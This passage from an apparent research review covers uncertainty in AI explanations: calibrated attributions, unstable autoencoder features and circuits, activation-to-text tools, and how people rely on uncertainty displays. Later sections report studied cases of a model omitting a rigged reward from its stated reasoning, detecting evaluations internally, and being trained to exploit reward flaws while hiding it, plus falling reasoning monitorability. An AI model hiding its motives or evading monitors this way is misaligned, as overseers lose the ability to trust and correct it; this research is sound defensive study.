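|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
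| 0.67 | 0.34 | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |

The score penalises the overconfident explanation heavily and is best for the narrowest intervals that still contain the results. An attribution of 0.67 scores best because it fits the three interventions equally well, although it is neither the loss from removing a feature nor the feature's fair share. If users only ever removed one feature at a time, an attribution of 1 would score best. Forecasting therefore lets users choose interventions according to their needs instead of arguing about definitions, but it doesn't identify a single correct attribution.

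Although people can measure the result for any one subset of features, they can't measure it for every subset, so a reader wants a short summary that also forecasts the results for untried ones. A fair test therefore has to use interventions that the explainer did not see. The forecast should also beat a simple baseline that ignores the explanation, such as the average drop from removing the same number of features from other inputs.

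### The closest attempt so far

No published work appears to score attributions in exactly this way, although parts of the idea exist. Muzellec and colleagues used gradients to predict how a network responds to small changes, and Jin and colleagues estimated the probability that revealing more features will leave a prediction unchanged. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) comes closest. It explains a prediction by selecting image regions and stating a confidence that these regions alone will preserve the predicted class.

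One calibration method keeps only the pixels whose attribution is above a cut-off and sets the rest to a fixed baseline. For each calibration image, it finds the highest cut-off at which the model still assigns the original class. It then chooses a cut-off low enough for about 95 per cent of the calibration images and applies it to new ones. The known answer used for calibration is whether the class stays the same, so the method needs no true explanations.

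These results are for photographs of ten kinds of animals. The explainer is FastSHAP, a network that learns to approximate Shapley values. One version selects single pixels, and the other selects super-pixels (small connected regions).

| Stated confidence | Class survived, super-pixels | Share of image kept | Class survived, single pixels | Share of image kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 49% | 95.2% | 83% |
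| 95% | 93.0% | 24% | 86.9% | 30% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 18% | 79.8% | 17% |
| 85% | 84.4% | 14% | 74.3% | 12% |

With super-pixels, the stated confidence is close to the observed frequency and always slightly too high. With single pixels, the explanations are clearly overconfident.

The full results cover five explainers, four ways of choosing the cut-off and six datasets. The main comparison for the playing-card dataset repeats FastSHAP's results at different confidence levels, which is presumably a copying error. In 71 of the other 100 combinations, the class stayed the same less than 95 per cent of the time, and the lowest figure was 73.2 per cent. Some of the small shortfalls could be due to chance, but one combination reached only 78.7 per cent on 9,312 test images.

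A gap in the proof probably explains much of this. Alkhatib and Lowry record the highest cut-off that preserves the class, and their theorem assumes that any lower one will too. But revealing more of an image can change the prediction. A network might recognise a dog from 10 per cent of the pixels, switch to "cat" at 30 per cent and return to "dog" at 60 per cent. The method would record the cut-off for 10 per cent, although a selection of 30 per cent would fail. Recording the highest cut-off below which the class never changes would close the gap but make the selections larger.

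The experiments also show why width matters. With KernelSHAP and super-pixels, the selection contained 94.5 per cent of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points, so although the class survived 95.7 per cent of the time on the animal photographs, this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Keeping the whole image 94.5 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise would produce the same mean and standard deviation. These explanations therefore seem to be almost the useless kind that meets its coverage target by returning everything.

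### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

An explanation could accurately predict how a network responds to interventions and still be of little use, because the interventions create unfamiliar inputs on which the response may be arbitrary. Alkhatib and Lowry acknowledge that some ways of removing features produce unrealistic combinations. They use a fixed baseline because it is simple and works with many explainers. Their abstract describes the selected regions as sufficient whatever the excluded regions contain, but their experiments show only that the selected regions are often sufficient when the excluded ones are set to the baseline.

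This objection does not undermine the coverage of such forecasts. If the experimenter alters calibration and test images in the same way, the two sets remain exchangeable, however strange they look. The intervals can therefore be calibrated even if the quantity they predict is of no interest. Calibrated Explanations has a more serious problem, because it calibrates on natural inputs and then applies the result to altered ones.

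One response is to discard implausible interventions. *Guarded explanations* describes the limits of a filter that does this, from the developers of Calibrated Explanations. The filter checks one or two representative values in each range, so other values in the range may still be implausible. It can also miss an unfamiliar original input. For example, if the data have only one feature, replacing its value with a typical one always produces a familiar input, however strange the original was. Filtering also leaves fewer interventions that separate features which normally change together, and only those interventions could distinguish model A (f(x) = x₁) from model B (f(x) = x₂).

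Researchers do not yet know whether intervals calibrated on artificial interventions also hold for natural ones. To test this, they could calibrate the intervals by blanking out parts of photographs, then photograph new scenes with and without a particular object and compare the change in the network's output with the forecast. Coverage should stay near 95 per cent for each network and for both small and large objects, and the forecasts should score better than the simple baseline that ignores the explanation. If coverage held only for blank patches, users should not rely on the intervals for anything else.

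## Uncertainty in explanations of large language models

An attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, but it does not describe the steps in between. Researchers who study large language models often want those steps, so they also use mechanistic accounts and written explanations. A mechanistic account identifies internal parts of the network and how they combine to produce a behaviour. A written explanation gives the reason in sentences, produced by the model itself or by a tool that translates the network's internal activity into text. Both usually come without error bars, and what an error bar would measure is less obvious than for an attribution, because the explanation is a diagram or a sentence instead of a number.

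### Features that depend on the random seed

As a language model reads text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, known as an activation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

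Training keeps the reconstruction error small and most of the strengths z at zero. Each of the m units is called a latent. If a latent is active mainly for something a person can recognise, such as percent signs, researchers treat it as a feature of the network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether repeating the training produces the same features. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the feature and between the directions that reconstruct it. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For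 autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

With seven more autoencoders in the comparison, an average of about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58 per cent chance of lacking a counterpart in each of the others, only about 1 per cent would lack one in all eight. Some latents must therefore appear in nearly every run, while others appear in only one. The number of other runs that contain a latent would be a more useful measure of its uncertainty than one overlap figure for the whole autoencoder.

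Some latents that appear in only one training run are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose generated a description of each latent and scored how well it predicted when the latent was active, where 1 is perfect. Widely shared latents scored higher on average, but one latent without a close counterpart, which responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, scored 0.91. The network may therefore represent a feature even if one autoencoder misses it.

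Two autoencoders can also have low overlap without either being wrong. Suppose that an activation encodes whether a verb is singular or plural, past or present, and active or passive, using six perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each value. One autoencoder could learn those six directions and use three at a time, while another could learn eight latents, one for each combination of values, and use one at a time. Both would reconstruct every activation exactly, but the similarity between a latent from one and a latent from the other would be at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, so none would count as shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

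The overlap between seeds depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and more overlap when they trained for longer. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the latents, gave more overlap than the newer TopK design, which keeps only the k strongest. But agreement between runs may come from the training procedure instead of the network, as with the ridge regressions that Marx and colleagues refitted.

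Neurons would avoid this problem, because they are fixed once the network is trained. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that they are easier to interpret than people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one model and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A description of a neuron would still be uncertain, because it depends on which texts someone examined to write it.

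### Circuits as statistical estimates

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A connection between two of these components is an edge, and a circuit is a subset of edges that reproduces most of a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers measure how much each edge matters:

S(e) = Y(x, with edge e taking its value from x′) − Y(x)

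Here x is a prompt, x′ is an altered prompt without the relevant cue, and Y measures the behaviour, for example the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Researchers average S over many prompts and keep the strongest edges. Computing exact edge scores requires extra runs for every edge, so they often estimate the scores from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies a gradient by the change in activation, and a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients do.

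*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and measures its variance. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates that score, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would cut both standard deviations to a tenth, so strong edges should be easy to identify. But choosing a circuit requires a cut-off, and if many edges score close to it, small errors can move many of them across.

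They then resampled each original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each sample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 72 per cent of each circuit's edges are also in the other. The two Llama models, with about a billion parameters each, gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes stability guarantees, warns that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

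The index was 0.790 for new datasets from the same kind of source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. However, two new datasets should differ about as much as two resampled ones of the same size, so something else probably contributes to the gap. For example, the averages for paraphrasing leave out one of the three tasks.

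The method's settings had an even larger effect. These are five of the seven combinations they tried on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the task is to complete a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. Each circuit is compared with the median circuit, which has 28 edges. The number of shared edges is calculated from the published sizes and Jaccard indices, and the error is how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

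| Estimator | Scores combined by | Replacement value | Edges | Jaccard index | Edges in common | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 1.000 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Altered prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Altered prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 15 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Altered prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 4 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Altered prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 3 | 0.20 |

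The 16-edge circuit is a smaller version of the 28-edge one, which contains all its edges, although their index of 0.571 looks like a serious disagreement. The 10-edge circuit is different, sharing only three edges with the median circuit, yet it has almost the same error.

The errors on another task are a reason for caution about concluding that the model has two separate mechanisms for this one. In that other task, the model had to name the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Five of the seven circuits had an error of exactly 0.69, although their sizes ranged from 3 to 12 edges. The choice of edges apparently made little difference, and a circuit with no edges might have scored the same. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 69 per cent of prompts explains very little, so its instability also reveals little about the model's mechanism.

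Some of this may be a weakness of gradient-based estimates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by replacing their values. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15 per cent.

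### More than one right circuit

If circuits vary because of noise, more data will make them agree. But several different circuits may be equally correct, in which case no amount of data will single one out. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues stress that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

A network with two redundant heads shows how it arises. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are both 1 when a cue is present and 0 otherwise, and that the output is

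min(1, h₁ + h₂)

Keeping only h₁ or only h₂ reproduces the output perfectly, and these two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0. Replacing either head's value alone leaves the output unchanged, so S is zero for both, but replacing both values reduces the output from 1 to 0. Models A and B were two networks that fitted the same data, whereas here a single network with known weights has two minimal circuits.

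ACDC tests each edge in turn and removes it if doing so changes the output distribution by less than a threshold. In this network it would remove whichever head it tested first and keep the other, so the order of testing would determine the explanation.

Real networks also contain backup components. Makou and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers disable important attention heads, other heads contribute more. They also describe another 2025 paper by Méloux and co-workers, who enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. Many networks had several circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

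Makou and colleagues looked for the same thing in language models, using a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and the model has to produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

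Circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of a full circuit's performance. The differences therefore do not show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Circuits also differed between repeated samples from the same band, with no sign that they computed different things.

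A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. Their procedure detected the difference in all six models for which they had confirmed it beforehand. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, depending on the model. It could still have missed specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

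The testing method also affects how good a circuit looks. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm discarded. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Both groups suggest ways to report the variation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For the redundant heads, an algorithm that picked one at random would average 0.5 and fail, even though every circuit it found worked perfectly. An algorithm that always tested h₁ first would score 1 and never reveal that h₁ was unnecessary. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. That worked well on their task, but if h₁ and h₂ each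 appeared in exactly half the runs, the resulting circuit would contain neither and would fail. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a probability distribution over whole circuits, which could show that the network needs one of the two heads and that either is enough.

### What an attribution graph leaves unexplained

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another and the final output on a single prompt, whereas a circuit describes a behaviour over many prompts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" that was active before the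 tool was called outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

The features never reproduce an activation a perfectly. They give a reconstruction â, and the graph adds an error node for the remainder, a − â. This node can influence later nodes, but it has no description, and the graph does not show where it came from. If the score of the chosen answer is 10, with 6 arriving through features and 4 through error nodes, the features account for 60 per cent of the score. One can also measure how often a replacement model, which uses the features in place of the original components and leaves out the errors, chooses the same next token as the real model.

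Both figures measure how much the explanation leaves out, not the probability that the rest is wrong. The missing 4 points could come from hundreds of small effects that don't matter to the explanation, or from one step that would change it completely. An explanation with no residual can still mislead. The autoencoders with six and eight latents for verb forms both reconstruct every activation exactly, so neither would leave any error nodes, but their graphs would contain different features. Mislabelling a feature also leaves the error nodes unchanged. To turn a residual into a probability, researchers would have to score how well many graphs with similar residuals predict the effects of interventions, as they can with attributions.

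### Translating activations into sentences

The main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor receives only this text and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

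1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

This measure does not require the text to be true. To make the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by another model, which had seen the original text but not the activations. That alone gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the share of false claims about the original text stayed roughly the same. The smaller residual therefore did not make individual claims more trustworthy, and a value of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true.

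Broad claims in an explanation are more likely to be true than specific ones. For a passage about Korean history, the claim that the text concerns the records of the Joseon dynasty is more likely to be right than one that names a king or quotes a source. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more often true. Deleting true claims from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to verify a single claim. All these checks concern claims about the input text, which readers can compare with the text itself. The results may not carry over to claims about what the model was planning.

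The wording of an explanation also varies, because the verbaliser samples its words at random. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the meaning rather than the exact words. They also trained versions of the verbaliser to answer specific questions about an activation. These versions' scores shifted by up to 10 per cent when the question was reworded, for example from asking why the assistant gave an answer to asking whether it had acted out of ethical concern. They also confidently gave made-up reasons. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one version gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

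One can test such a sentence by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes. The verbaliser's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the edit affected something that influences the output, although the method is far from precise. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

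Tools that produce single words instead of sentences also have reliability problems. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses average gradients to read out the concepts at a layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that gradients from some token positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version gives little or no weight to the groups of activations that cause this and removes spurious words from the result. It recovered intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably in their tests, but someone who sees only the cleaned list cannot tell how noisy the original was.

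### A score that is not a probability

Developers particularly want to know whether a model represents a situation as a test, because it might then behave differently than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6, translated the activations into text, and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned a test.

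They compared these rates with 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 of which (4 per cent) they flagged. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5 per cent is not clearly different from ordinary sessions. The rates also depend on the number of tokens. If each text had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a response with 50 texts would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a response with 500 texts would have a 39 per cent chance.

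Changes in the score are more informative than its level. The score fell or stayed the same when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested. They say they have not shown that the score is calibrated, and that a score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. On one evaluation, about blackmail, the score was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test.

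### Influences that models leave out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in translations of the model's activations. When they edited these translations to say that even numbers were penalised and steered the model accordingly, it gave more odd numbers, and the effect was larger than that of steering in a random direction.

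The omission rate in this setting was 100 per cent, but this does not show how often omissions occur in ordinary use. The effect depended on the size of the reward and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

The experiment is easy to interpret because the model never gave an even number without the clue, so the clue must have caused every even answer. Most cases are less clear. Suppose a model answers "B" to 30 of 100 questions on its own and to 50 when a clue points to B, and that the clue never turns the model away from B. The clue then caused 20 of the 50 answers, but if the model answers at random, we can't tell which 20. If 15 of the 50 explanations mention the clue, the share of those 20 that omit it could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent. Studies that report omission rates therefore need to test the model without the clue as well, preferably repeating each question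 many times.

Omissions may become more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

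A confidence score does not show whether an explanation is faithful, because it normally refers to the answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of text. The separate "confidence" they report turned out to be a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, so it adds no information. Even an independent and well-calibrated confidence in the answer would not show whether the stated reason was the real one. Opus 4.6 could be certain to answer with an even number while its explanation left out the reward. Whether a model's confidence in its own explanation tracks faithfulness is a separate question. Testing this would require asking for that confidence directly and comparing it with the effect of removing the stated reason.

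### The case for partial accounts

Many researchers would reply that an explanation need not be complete or unique to be useful. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, measuring progress by experiment. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to being tested. Paulo and Belrose also describe an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses.

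Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is concern that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor, which makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect activations directly. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that people still know little about their limits.

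Practical results support the case for partial accounts. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Translations of the model's activations into text referred to that language well before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Some details in the translations of the activations were false, but this didn't matter because the training data confirmed the hypothesis independently.

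This works when an explanation suggests something that people can check, but much less well when they want to conclude that something is absent. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a model that others had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to hide this. Auditors with the text-translation tool, which read a layer just before the middle of the network, could identify the cause even without access to the training data. Versions of the tool trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual habits but never the underlying motive, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditors. Someone who had used only the later-layer versions or sparse autoencoders and found nothing might have declared the model safe.

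### An error bar for a circuit or a sentence

An error bar for a circuit would have to cover the choice of prompts, the estimator, the cut-off and the replacement values, as well as the autoencoder's random seed if the circuit consists of features. Separate percentages for each edge would hide substitutes such as h₁ and h₂. It is more informative to give an interval for something measurable, such as how often the circuit alone will reproduce the model's answer on new prompts, and to list known substitutes and the unexplained residual alongside it.

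A one-sentence explanation of a model's output usually makes several claims. "The model chose an even number because its instructions reward even numbers" implies that the activations represent the reward, that the reward changed the answer, and perhaps that nothing else mattered. Editing the activation tests whether the representation influences the output, and removing the reward from the instructions tests whether the reward changed the answer. No single experiment can rule out every other influence. The whole explanation can't be more probable than its least probable claim, so a tool that is right about the theme 90 per cent of the time may deserve much less confidence about the cause. The 90 per cent figure would also have to hold when someone rewords the question, samples the text again or reads a different layer.

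It remains open whether any tool can provide such probabilities for models on which nobody has tested it. Researchers could train language models with known hidden motives, backup mechanisms and responses to clues, along with some that have none of these. They could calibrate the intervals and probabilities on some of the models and test them on others with different kinds of motive and mechanism. The probabilities would have to stay calibrated in each new group, and the tool would have to raise no more false alarms than stated on models without hidden motives. For circuits, the intervals would have to contain the measured effects of interventions that the discovery algorithm never tried, including removing several components at once, because only that would reveal the backups.

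## How people use explanations that show uncertainty

A calibrated interval is useful only if people make better decisions when they see it. The digit-masking study by Slack and colleagues could not test this, because participants never saw an interval. Researchers who test it usually look for appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system but still have to use it, or trust it and accept its wrong advice.

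### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of reliance, because a person who reached the same answer alone may have ignored the advice. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision, show the advice and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

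RAIR = switches to correct advice / (switches to correct advice + wrong answers kept)

RSR = correct answers kept / (correct answers kept + switches to wrong advice)

Suppose a person disagrees with a model 40 times, and the model is right in 30 of those cases and the person in 10. If the person follows the model 60 per cent of the time regardless of who is right, RAIR is 0.6, RSR is 0.4 and 22 final answers are correct. If a new display makes the person follow it 80 per cent of the time, again regardless of who is right, RAIR rises to 0.8, RSR falls to 0.2 and 26 answers are correct. Accuracy improves, but the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were right in fewer than half of the disagreements, the same display would lower accuracy.

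Explanations often seem to work this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off for explanations that include examples. RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher than with feature-based explanations, and RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower than with no explanation. Both ranges are wide and start near zero, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

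Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found that the intervention had a positive effect in 7 studies, a negative effect in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so there is little evidence on experts.

### Show the uncertainty or suppress it

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) is the most direct test of uncertainty inside an attribution. Participants judged wines from five chemical measurements, some of them uncertain, with help from a model that predicted a quality score from 0 to 100. They had to accept wines above 50 and reject the rest. The ordinary display showed each measurement's contribution to the score as a bar.

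"Show" added a range to each bar, calculated by varying the uncertain measurements within their error. "Suppress" penalised LIME's regression for giving weight to uncertain measurements, so their bars shrank and other bars grew to make up part of the difference. In one example, an error of ±1.0 in the alcohol percentage reduced alcohol's contribution from 2.5 to 1.3. A fourth display combined "Show" and "Suppress".

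The analysis covered 131 online workers. Each used two displays, with 15 wines for each:

| | Ordinary bars | Show | Suppress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust, from −3 to 3 | 1.35 | no significant change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Seconds per decision | 15.3 | 18.3 | no significant change | no significant change |

Showing the ranges added three seconds per wine and did not improve decisions. The fall from 12.6 to 12.0 was not significant either. When shown the ranges, people who tolerate uncertainty well gave scores about 2.1 points from the model's, while less tolerant people gave scores about 3.6 points away. An average over all users does not show this difference.

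Suppression looks better on every measure, but the study could not show whether it produced appropriate reliance, because Wang, Zhang and Lim deliberately used cases on which the model did well. Anything that made people follow the model more therefore also made them more accurate. They expect that suppression would also increase trust in wrong predictions. Suppression also makes the explanation less faithful, because the suppressed bars approximate what the model would do with a clean measurement instead of what it did with the noisy one.

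In interviews, 12 other people showed mixed understanding. Several could now trace how an uncertain measurement made the final score uncertain. But one thought the ranges on the bars added to the score's own range, when they were a breakdown of it. Another believed that a low vinegar reading should count in the wine's favour. She saw a contribution of −0.1 with a range of ±1.0 and used the range to raise her own estimate by a full point, so an interval can help people justify what they already believed.

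### Four sources behind one interval

The ranges in the wine study came from measurement error alone. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, reviewed 92 papers and sorted the uncertainty that affects a decision into four sources:

- **Data:** missing, outdated or inaccurate values, in training or in use.
- **Model:** limits of the model class, its training and its knowledge.
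- **Explanation method:** sampling, settings and simplification.
- **Human:** the user's own doubts about the task, the system or their judgement.

They found that researchers mostly study these sources in isolation, and that there is little empirical evidence on how any of them affects trust, reliance and decisions. That matters for a display because the same interval can call for different responses. A user who sees only a wide range on the alcohol bar cannot tell whether someone should measure the wine again, the model needs more training data, or the explainer needs more perturbations.

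Even experts can mistake one source of uncertainty for another. In a study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that plots how features and their interactions affect a prediction, one participant mistook the uncertainty drawn around a feature's effect for uncertainty about the model's prediction. All the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and all eventually understood the plot, but an ordinary user may have nobody to explain it.

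### Trust, understanding and accuracy

In the position paper *Explainability and uncertainty*, Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025) argue that combining explanations with uncertainty estimates could reduce over-reliance in healthcare. They concede that clinicians find uncertainty measures hard to interpret and use. Later experiments provide more evidence of this difficulty than of reduced over-reliance.

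In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with 95 per cent prediction intervals. Participants often misread the intervals, which also made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would help someone who had been too sure, but it is of little use to someone who has misread the interval. Explanations of the system's scheduling advice were popular but did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice.

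Verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" seem to lower people's reliance on advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging reduced both confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite work in which communicating uncertainty reduced over-reliance. These results are compatible, because people who accept advice less often overall also accept wrong advice less often.

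Numerical confidence can better guide when people rely on a model and still not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the model. If a model is right 55 per cent of the time on doubtful cases and the user 50 per cent, a display that persuades the user to override the model makes decisions worse. An uncertainty display can help only when the user knows something the model doesn't, or can get help elsewhere.

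The accuracy people observe in a model may matter more than any display of uncertainty. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work is described in the same paper, found that observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, found that different ways of framing uncertainty did not have uniform effects on trust and reliance. The drivers' later trust also depended on how accurate they thought the tool had been on the first day.

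Showing people ranges can make them rely more on a model without helping them understand it better. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group saw ranges of feature values that would change the model's prediction, another saw single values that would change it, a third saw feature importance scores, and a control group saw no explanation. These ranges describe the model's behaviour and are not error bars, but the study is a useful test of whether people cope better with ranges than with single numbers.

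| Measure | Ranges compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Error in estimating the true price, with the model's prediction visible | Significantly smaller |
| Error in guessing what the model would predict | No significant difference |
| Choosing the model over one's own estimate | Significantly more often |
| The same choice with 3 of 10 features hidden | No significant difference |

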